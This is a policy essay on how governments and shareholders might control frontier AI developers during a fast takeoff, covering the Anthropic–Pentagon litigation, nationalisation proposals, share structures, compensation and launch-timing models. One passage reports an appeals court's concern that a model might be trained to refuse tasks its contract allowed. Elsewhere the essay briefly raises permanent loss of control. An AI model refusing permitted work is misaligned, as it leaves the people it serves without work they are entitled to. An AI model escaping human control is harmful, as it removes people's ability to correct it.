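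She also concluded that the security argument was a pretext. The Pentagon wrote its four-page justification one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, then dropped the claim when Anthropic showed that it could not access or alter a deployed model. The day after the designation, the official who had written the justification emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* adds that she thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology if officials had given it a hearing.

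Anthropic lost one claim, in which it cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected it because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Telling the government's own agencies what software to use is much easier to defend than seizing steel mills, the action at issue in *Youngstown*. Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

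But Anthropic lost a second case. The Pentagon had also designated the company under a different statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, and companies must challenge those designations in the appeals court in Washington. That court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The vote was two to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier could be a risk without having a bad motive.

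Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use. The appeals judges were more concerned with how Anthropic would train its next model. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but tests may miss a tendency that appears only in rare situations. If self-improvement brings new models more often, the Pentagon will also have to trust its supplier's training methods more often.

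Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best argument for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical military AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. An army does need to know that its equipment will work, but this supports choosing another supplier, and Hegseth himself said that the Pentagon had many others. It does not justify banning contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

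On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies can use Claude, and so can contractors in their other work.

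The dispute shows that excluding a developer gives a government little control over it. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and neither designation affected how fast it developed its models. The Pentagon also found it hard to do without those models. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. Press reports cited in Lin's order say that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. Exclusion works best against a developer that depends heavily on the government and is easy to replace. A leader in a takeoff would be hard to replace and wouldn't need the government much.

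Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court decided whether the government can compel a developer to supply a model on the government's terms. The dispute also does not fit very well with the gradual view of state control, which assumes that officials will choose measures in response to security needs. If Lin is right, officials chose the measure they used here to punish a critic.

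### What did Washington do, and what did others propose?

The Trump administration used much softer methods with the industry as a whole. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, covering internal controls, outside audits and security. The commitment could still help developers pace themselves if the auditors checked how fast each developer was progressing. But a company can ignore a voluntary commitment when a rival pulls ahead, which is when the commitment matters most.

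Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October, argues that no US authority had the legal power to halt a dangerous frontier model. It calls for licences, independent testing before release and a public power to stop deployment, because nobody can pay compensation after an existential disaster. These measures would give the state substantial control without ownership. They would also affect the race more directly than the Pentagon's measures did, since a regulator that can refuse a licence can control how fast the race moves. But to govern recursive self-improvement, the regulator would also need power over models that a company uses only internally.

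The year's most prominent proposals were about ownership. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In a later interview with *Time*, Trump said only "I might". A stake like the one the government holds in Intel would give the public a share of the profits but would not let officials decide how fast a developer advances its AI.

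In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should rescue and fully nationalise the two companies if investors give up on them. They argue that frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors only slightly behind. Under their proposal, the government would split each company in two. The researchers would work in national laboratories supervised by Congress, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres.

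This plan would take two developers out of the race. Their laboratories would aim to make AI useful rather than to reach AGI, and Congress could limit training according to its cost and public benefit. But the plan depends on the companies failing, and in a takeoff they would probably be more valuable than ever. Schneier and Sanders would also pay researchers like civil servants and let those who objected leave. If private rivals were still hiring, many of the best researchers would join them, and the race would continue among private developers.

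In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalizing the companies without waiting for them to fail. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, which he thinks oligarchs should not own. Adam Thierer answers such arguments in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says that every major technological revolution has produced calls for central control in the name of safety, security or sharing wealth. That history is a good reason to distrust vague appeals to danger, but it is a weaker reply to specific ones, because governments kept control of nuclear weapons and few people think they should have left them to the market.

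A government could also control the resources developers need instead of the developers themselves. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes how Henry Ford tried in 1921 to buy government factories and lease a dam on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down, and the dam later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Kim says advocates want a similar public role in computing, electricity and data. Others propose golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake. A government could use a golden share to stop a dangerous training run without managing the rest of the company, but only if officials heard about the run in time.

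### How the Chinese state directs its developers

China already combines several of these methods. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. State-backed investors hold small stakes with special rights in some companies, including ByteDance. The state also supplies capital and computing power, and the law requires companies to help its intelligence services. In 2025, officials discouraged large technology companies from buying some Nvidia chips, partly to build demand for Chinese ones.

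Chinese officials can also act quickly. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. A Chinese developer ordered to stop training would have little hope of winning an injunction like the one Anthropic won.

China has not merged its AI developers into one project. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are not state-owned, and they compete for the same users, staff and scarce chips. The 2023 rules mainly control what models output in public, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. They would therefore not cover a Chinese company that used an unreleased model to build its successor. China has strong means of directing its developers, but its published rules include little on how fast they may improve their models.

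Under an international agreement to pause AI development, the Chinese government could probably enforce the pause at home more easily than the American government could. But foreign governments would still have to verify that it had done so, and the Chinese government's control over its companies could also let it keep them from revealing a secret project.

### What would a single project do to the race?

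Merging the American developers would end the race between them, and the Oxford race model shows how this could make the leader safer. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of an American rival and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one, and enmity is 0.5 between the American companies and 1 between the countries. The American rival has a reason to overtake if the leader's safety level exceeds 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The Chinese rival has a reason to only if that level exceeds 0.4/1, or 0.4. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.2 while both rivals remain, but up to 0.4 if the government merges the two American companies.

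China's response could reverse the gain. If China responded with its own merged project and cut the gap to 0.15, the highest safety level would fall to 0.15, below its level before the American merger. Pooling chips might widen the American lead enough to prevent this. But a national project would also publicly signal that the United States considered AI decisive, and by the logic of deterrence by sabotage, it would give rivals a clear target.

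Pooling computing power can be dangerous in itself. In the example with r = 2, capability would become infinite in twelve months if nothing limited it. A merger that doubled k, the speed of improvement at a given capability, would cut that to six months. The project could instead spend the extra computing power on safety research, but a government that had set it up to beat China might not choose to. Pooling matters most if large experiments are the bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

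A single project would probably be easier to protect from spies, because the government could concentrate its best defenders on fewer sites and vet all their staff. But a thief who got in would find the work of all the former rivals in one place. Vetting also takes time. The Pentagon spent 18 months on Anthropic's clearance for top secret work, and a project that excluded foreign researchers would lose many of the people who build frontier models. Supporters of racing see this delay as a serious drawback, though people who want to pace the frontier might welcome it, provided China did not use the time to catch up.

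Researchers at Forethought lean against a single Western AI project, mainly because it would concentrate power. They think it could either help or hurt security and the West's position in the race with China. Concentration of power becomes a more serious concern as AI takes over the research. Large projects have always needed thousands of people, any of whom might refuse an order or warn the public, but a project that relied mostly on AI systems would need far fewer.

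The Pentagon dispute also supports their view. Anthropic could refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with other customers and the money to sue. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so Anthropic could not veto military policy. In a single national project, an objector would have no other customers, and the government would have no second opinion about whether its models were safe.

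The government could get some of the benefits of a merger without one. It could give several developers the same protection against spies, or sponsor an agreement on the pace of development under the Defense Production Act. It could also allocate chips so that no developer gained by racing. These measures would preserve some independent judgement among developers, although each would still know that its rivals were close behind.

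### Could a government act in time?

A takeover would have to be fast enough to matter. Past cases show how long the relevant steps can take:

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First agencies block Claude after Trump's order | Hours |
| Court suspends the order | 27 days |
| Regulator takes over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after a new law, 2008 | 38 days |
| Supreme Court rules against Truman's seizure of the steel mills | 55 days |
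| METR assesses Anthropic's acceleration | 11 weeks |
| Anthropic gets clearance for top secret work | 18 months |

The 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies close to collapse, is the most encouraging case for a government that wants to act quickly. Congress passed a law in July that let a new regulator take control of them. Because that power was already in place, the regulator could take control of both companies over a weekend in September. It replaced both chief executives and took over the boards' powers, while existing shareholders kept their shares.

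In the example with r = 2, the leader's capability doubles after six months and reaches the ceiling after eleven. Suppose the government notices the doubling at once, takes eleven weeks to confirm it and then needs 38 days to take over. It gains control about 9.8 months into the takeoff, when the leader is more than five times as capable as at the start and about five weeks from the ceiling. If Congress still had to pass a law and debated it for more than five weeks, the leader would reach the ceiling before the government took control. The same delay would matter less in Davidson and Houlden's median case, where growth accelerates much more slowly.

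Stopping a takeoff is easier than running one. To stop it, officials need control of the data centres, which are few, large and dependent on the electricity grid. To run it safely, they also need people who understand the models and can tell whether the AI systems are following instructions. Most of those people work for the developers and could resign. An unprepared government might therefore be able to halt the leading project but not continue it, and halting it would be a hard choice if the government believed that China was close behind.

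A law passed in advance would solve the problem of speed, but it would create a standing power that officials could abuse, as the Pentagon dispute shows. Congress had required a written finding and a search for less intrusive measures, yet Hegseth announced the result before the Pentagon wrote the justification. Lin suspended his measures within a month, but a month is a long time in a fast takeoff, and a court can't easily undo the harm once the state has a developer's secrets. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring an independent evaluator to confirm the acceleration before any takeover and a court to review the decision within days, and by ending the state's control automatically unless Congress renewed it.

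## What would shareholders own and control during a takeoff?

A share usually gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote on who runs it, but owners can lose either while keeping the share. When the US government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, for example, shareholders lost their vote, and from 2012 the Treasury also took almost all of the companies' profits. Most shareholders in AI developers already have little say, because founders, a trust or a charity choose the directors. Their claim on profits could become enormously valuable in a takeoff, but only if people kept control of the technology and governments respected the claim.

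### Who holds the votes?

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, the most of any first share sale on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at that price, so the buyers got about 7 per cent of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before such a sale, describes five classes of share:

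| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | Almost none |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Other employees | No | Only on certain limited matters |

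The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The founders choose the other three through their Class F share, so public investors cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders could control it if a simple majority is enough. The founders also hold Class A shares, and in total they own about an eighth of the company and cast about 61 per cent of the votes on general matters.

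The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it elects could. Those directors have been a majority of the board since April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. Once that happens, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so outside investors would take longer to replace them.

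OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove all of OpenAI's directors. The Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares after a reorganisation in October 2025, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that. To get the attorneys general of California and Delaware to consent to the reorganisation, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release, but this power may not cover models that OpenAI uses only for its own research, which are the kind that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

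The agreement could also change. An academic critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it because its structure made a share sale difficult. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, but in September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

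Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but casts about 60 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. These percentages are close to those of Anthropic's founders, but Zuckerberg can choose the whole board by himself. Meta has no trust or foundation that could overrule him, and no public benefit purpose in its charter. If he decided to race or to pause, other shareholders could not outvote him.

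Even an ordinary majority of shareholders might vote too late. Companies normally elect directors once a year, but in the earlier example with r = 2, the leader goes from twice its starting capability to the ceiling in five months. This could happen between two annual meetings, so shareholders would need to have already elected directors they trusted.

### Could directors pause a profitable model?

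Directors have two main fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first. Neither obliges them to take every profitable opportunity. Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest acted carefully and in good faith. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court refused to make the directors of the Chicago Cubs baseball team install floodlights, although a shareholder argued that the team would earn more from night games.

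The directors of an ordinary company are legally safest if they can show that a pause benefits shareholders. Suppose a model would earn $10 billion but has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so pausing benefits shareholders. If outsiders would bear most of the damage and the company would lose only $200 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion, and pausing costs shareholders $6 billion on average. Directors could still justify the pause by citing the danger of new regulation or a ruined reputation, and a court would rarely check their calculations.

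Directors would be more exposed to legal challenge if they said openly that shareholders' returns did not matter. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Craigslist's controlling shareholders defended a measure they had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, as a way to protect the website's public-service culture. A Delaware court struck the measure down, holding that a for-profit company could not pursue that aim at its shareholders' expense.

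A public benefit corporation avoids most of this problem. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Their decision satisfies the law if it is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and at least one person of sound judgment would approve it. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose. That warning would make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company had misled them.

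Shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, few enough that many investment funds could sue. People who fear the company's models but own no shares cannot sue. The law gives directors as much leeway to keep going as to pause, so it does not require a pause.

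Money may therefore constrain directors more than the law does. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brought in roughly $79 billion more. It has committed to $69.8 billion of purchases and leases over the following 12 months, and could pay for three years at that rate without revenue. But its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and later payments will probably be larger. Anthropic could probably afford a short pause, but a long one might depend on whether customers kept paying for its existing models.

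On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing is less reassuring. He says that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will pace itself only if the whole industry does. Anthropic had already delayed one model by six weeks on its own, which supports Amodei's promise, but only weakly because the delay was so short.

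Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic's public purpose might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. The first trade was at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offer price, so demand was strong despite any such discount. Buyers may have accepted the risk of a pause or doubted that one would happen.

### What would the government have to pay?

If the US government took a developer outright, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners "just compensation". Courts usually set this at the fair market value on the date of the taking, meaning the price an informed buyer would pay a willing seller. In a takeoff, that value could change so quickly that the amount owed would depend largely on which date was used.

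Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance of being worth $20 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. If investors price it at its expected value, that price is $1 trillion. If a breakthrough then raises the chance of success to 50 per cent, the price rises to $10 trillion. A government that took over the company just before the breakthrough would pay $9 trillion less than one that took it over just after. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it would find the later price very hard to pay. So it has a financial reason to act early, while the evidence of a takeoff is still weak.

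Secrecy makes the price harder to determine. If the developer kept its breakthrough secret, the market might still value the company at $1 trillion on the day of the taking. The owners would argue that an informed buyer would have paid $10 trillion. The government could cite the market price, and the owners would have to reveal how close the company was to success to rebut it.

Courts also leave out of compensation value that comes from the government's own needs. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a tugboat requisitioned in wartime could not claim the part of the boat's price that the government's demand had created. The government could similarly argue that some of a developer's value came from the national need to stay ahead of China. The developer could reply that it had millions of private customers.

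Fear of a government takeover would lower the share price long before one happened. Suppose investors see a 50 per cent chance that, if the company succeeds, the government will buy them out for $1 trillion. Success would then bring them an average of $10.5 trillion (half of $20 trillion plus half of $1 trillion). A 5 per cent chance of that is worth $0.525 trillion, so today's price falls from $1 trillion to about $0.53 trillion. A buyout on those terms would break the usual rule of paying market value at the time of the takeover, because the company would be worth $20 trillion by then. But investors might fear that Congress would set an earlier valuation date and that the courts would allow it.

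A government can often avoid paying shareholders by regulating a developer instead of buying it. Courts rarely treat a rule as a taking if the owner still has a profitable business. A law that stopped a developer from training new models could therefore halve its share price without the government owing any compensation.

Compensation also makes up for lost money better than for lost control. Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares let their holders decide who runs the company but carry no claim on profits, so a court might find that they had little market value. The people with the most control over the company's pace could lose that control and be paid only for their ordinary shares.

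### Would fear of a buyout slow the race?

Expecting a buyout should weaken competition between AI developers because it reduces what owners gain from success. This is an inference, since nobody has measured the effect. In the example, each extra percentage point in the probability of success is worth $200 billion without the threat of a buyout but only $105 billion with it, so owners would pay about half as much for faster progress. Raising money would also be harder, since selling a tenth of the company would bring in $53 billion instead of $100 billion.

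A smaller prize does not necessarily make developers more careful, because the owners also lose less if an accident ruins their chance of success. In the Oxford race model, multiplying every payoff by the same factor leaves each team's choice of safety unchanged. A smaller prize would mainly affect how much developers spend.

Expecting a buyout could also speed up the race if moving faster helps a developer avoid one. Suppose success is worth $20 trillion to the owners without a buyout and $1 trillion with one. At a moderate pace, the developer has a 5 per cent chance of success and, if it succeeds, a 50 per cent chance of being bought out. Rushing cuts its chance of success to 3 per cent but leaves the government so little time that the chance of a buyout falls to 10 per cent. Success is then worth $18.1 trillion on average, so rushing has an expected value of $0.543 trillion, slightly more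 than the $0.525 trillion from the moderate pace. The owners would gain by rushing even though it makes failure more likely.

The threat of government seizure could slow the race, but a developer that could finish before the government acted would have a reason to speed up. A firm promise to pay shareholders full market value on the day of the seizure would remove that reason, but it would also restore the full financial reward for winning. Founders who cared more about control than money would find little reassurance in the promise and might still hurry to finish before officials stepped in.

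### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes to protect owners from expropriation and let as many people as possible become owners. One or more companies would develop AGI under ordinary corporate law, with shares open to buyers worldwide, including the governments and citizens of rival states. The host government would still regulate the companies and could halt a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and any one country's holdings could be capped, for example at 20 per cent.

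Bostrom gives three main reasons for this model. It relies on property law, which is old and tested, rather than on a new institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people at home and abroad a personal reason to defend the company's independence. Governments could also adopt the model quickly because the present system already resembles it. He compares it mainly with a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States.

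He also compares how unequal ownership would be, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares and 0.96 for an American project in which every citizen had an equal stake. But the first figure covers shares in general, and the votes in Anthropic are far more concentrated. Wide ownership of the company has also only begun. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that it set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for retail investors. The offering was about 7 per cent of the company, so their portion is at most about 1.5 per cent of the company. Pension and index funds will spread ownership further, but fund managers will usually cast the votes.

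Foreign ownership might make the race between states slightly safer. If the rival owned a fifth of the leader and this reduced enmity from 1 to 0.8, then in the Oxford model the highest safety level of a leader with a capability lead of 0.2 would rise from 0.2 to 0.25. Bostrom also expects only a marginal effect under present conditions. He concedes that even a heavily invested rival might keep its own project for fear that the United States would restrict access to the best AI, since dividends would not make up for the lost security.

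The model's greatest weakness is that it relies on property rights just when governments would be most tempted to violate them. Bostrom admits that a successful AGI company would be more vulnerable to expropriation than a defence contractor, because it would earn huge profits, employ few people and perhaps be blamed for mass unemployment. As safeguards, he suggests treaties, overseas data centres, and even cryptographic keys that a group of foreign governments could jointly use to shut down data centres in the United States if the US government seized the company.

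These protections have drawbacks. Overseas data centres give spies more places to steal model weights. Shutdown keys would give rival states an agreed way to sabotage the leader, and Washington might refuse to accept them. Treaties and pledges are easier to get, but a government that believed its survival was at stake could break them, and its courts might take weeks to respond.

A takeoff could also undermine property rights without any seizure. A shareholder's claim is worth something only if a court can enforce it against the company. If the company gained a decisive strategic advantage, it might be able to ignore the courts, and if nobody controlled its AI systems, the shares could be worthless. This objection is less serious because Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence. But in a fast takeoff that period might last only months, and shareholders would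 then be relying on the few people in key positions more than on the law. Bostrom accepts that the outcome would depend heavily on those people's judgement in that case.

Other critics object that the model would legitimise a vast windfall, and lasting influence, for founders and early investors who they believe made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that these people invested time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Those who disapprove of what they did can withhold praise. Governments could also tax very large gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10 per cent on gains above $1 trillion or 1 per cent of GDP, as long as the rate stayed well below 100 per cent.

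The tax would have to start at a lower threshold to affect many people. Each Anthropic founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If the company's value rose to $20 trillion without any new shares, each stake would be worth about $360 billion, which is well below $1 trillion and only slightly above 1 per cent of American GDP. A tax on gains also doesn't change who holds the votes, and the Class F share produces no income to tax. Bostrom has a better answer on power, which is to require both the company and the government to approve a major step. That would check the founders if officials can keep up with them, but it would give ordinary shareholders no more control.

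### A public share of the profits

A government could also give citizens a claim on AI profits without asking them to buy shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends small public stakes held by a wealth fund that is independent of the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have limited or no voting rights, and the company would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law. He wants these limits because a state that profits from a developer may become reluctant to restrain it. Bostrom sees the same incentive as a protection for the company. Both are probably right, because the incentive makes expropriation less likely but could also make officials slower to order a costly pause.

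Officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake in the company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each US resident. At $20 trillion, it would be worth $1 trillion, or about $2,900 each. Such a stake would give the public some of the gains from a takeoff but barely reduce what private shareholders could gain, so it would probably have little direct effect on the race between developers.

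The US government's 2025 investment in Intel is a partial precedent. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, but it also received a warrant that lets it buy another 5 per cent of the company at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The warrant discourages that decision while leaving ordinary business to the company. A similar warrant could penalise an AI developer for breaking a safety commitment, for example by shutting out its outside evaluators.

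Under a windfall clause, which researchers in Oxford proposed in 2020, a developer promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose it promises 20 per cent of annual profits above $1.2 trillion, which is about 1 per cent of world output. A company that earned $2 trillion would then give away $160 billion, while a company worth $20 trillion that earned $1 trillion would owe nothing. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely, so a developer can sign it more easily. Unlike a public stake, it also gives the government no reason to protect a company whose profits are large but below the threshold.

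Keeping the promise in a windfall clause would be harder. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its charity. The reorganisation of October 2025 removed the cap and instead gave the charity ordinary shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A windfall clause would need an independent party with the right to enforce it and the power to collect from a company that might by then be richer than most states.

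## Who gains and who loses if the transition comes earlier or later?

A person can reasonably want a takeoff to start early but proceed slowly, since its start date and its length are separate questions. Suppose that people benefit from advanced AI only once the takeoff is over, that a disaster on the way would kill everyone, and that a slow takeoff halves the risk of disaster because researchers have longer to work on safety. The last two columns show the chance of living to see the benefits for someone whose annual risk of dying from other causes is 3 or 10 per cent.

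| Takeoff | Disaster risk | 3% yearly death risk | 10% yearly death risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts after 1 year, lasts 1 year | 20% | 75% | 65% |
| Starts after 1 year, lasts 4 years | 10% | 77% | 53% |
| Starts after 4 years, lasts 1 year | 20% | 69% | 47% |

The healthier person does best with an early, slow takeoff. The other is too ill to wait for the extra safety a slow takeoff brings, and does best with an early, fast one. A late start helps neither, because in this example nobody makes AI safer before the takeoff begins.

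A late start can help if developers use the time before it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slowing a takeoff adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it is safer only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

In Gan's main scenario, a full-speed takeoff takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in permanent loss of control. He takes that figure from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He then considers a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research before the takeoff starts. Since computing power keeps growing, the developer can later follow the full-speed schedule with a smaller share of it and use the rest for safety research. The takeoff still takes 18 months, and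 no milestone arrives more than a year late. The risk falls to 8 per cent even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures all depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

### One person's trade-off

Let m be a person's chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next year, and p the chance that the transition to superintelligence kills them if it happens now. They survive an immediate transition with probability 1 − p. If a year's delay lowers the risk to p′, they survive both the year and the transition with probability (1 − m)(1 − p′). Waiting improves their chances if

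p − p′ > m(1 − p)/(1 − m).

If an immediate transition carries a 20 per cent risk of death, someone with a 3 per cent yearly death risk from other causes, typical of people in their seventies, gains from a one-year delay if it cuts the transition risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points. A young adult with a yearly death risk of 0.1 per cent gains if the delay cuts the transition risk by more than 0.08 points. The more dangerous the transition, the smaller the cut needed. At a transition risk of 80 per cent, the older person needs a cut of only 0.6 points, because they would probably not have survived an immediate transition.

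The formula counts only survival and leaves out the value of the extra year lived before the transition. If the transition gave survivors 60 more years whenever it came, that extra year would add to their total, and the older person's threshold would fall from 2.5 to about 0.8 points. If it gave them 1,400 years, one more would hardly change the threshold. The formula also leaves out future generations and the person's concern for other people.

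### How long should people now alive want to wait?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to everyone now alive. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since 170,000 people die every day without it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it now rather than never would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

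In Bostrom's model, the best launch date depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by 1 per cent of its current level each year, launching at once is best. The best wait is eight months at 10 per cent a year, 2.6 years at 50 per cent and 1.3 years at 90 per cent. The wait is longest at intermediate rates because waiting achieves little when progress is slow, and fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch.

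Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away. The risk falls by 10 per cent a year until AGI arrives, much faster for the first few months afterwards, and then by 25 per cent over the following year. If the initial risk was 20 per cent and people could choose when to reach AGI and when to deploy it, they would do best to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

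His base case probably makes the waits too short, even on his own terms. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes that each has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying every year. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With that rate in his formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. Death rates among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait would be shorter than 11 years, but still several years. The difference shrinks if life after the transition would be far better as well as longer, because people who die waiting would then lose more.

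An average also doesn't show how much people differ, so the next table applies Bostrom's formula to individuals, again with a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Yearly death risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 3% | None |
| 1% | 9 years |
| 0.1% | 41 years |

The last figure is too high, since a young adult's death rate would rise over 41 years. Still, no single date suits both the old and the young. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from a risky launch. A policy that gave priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

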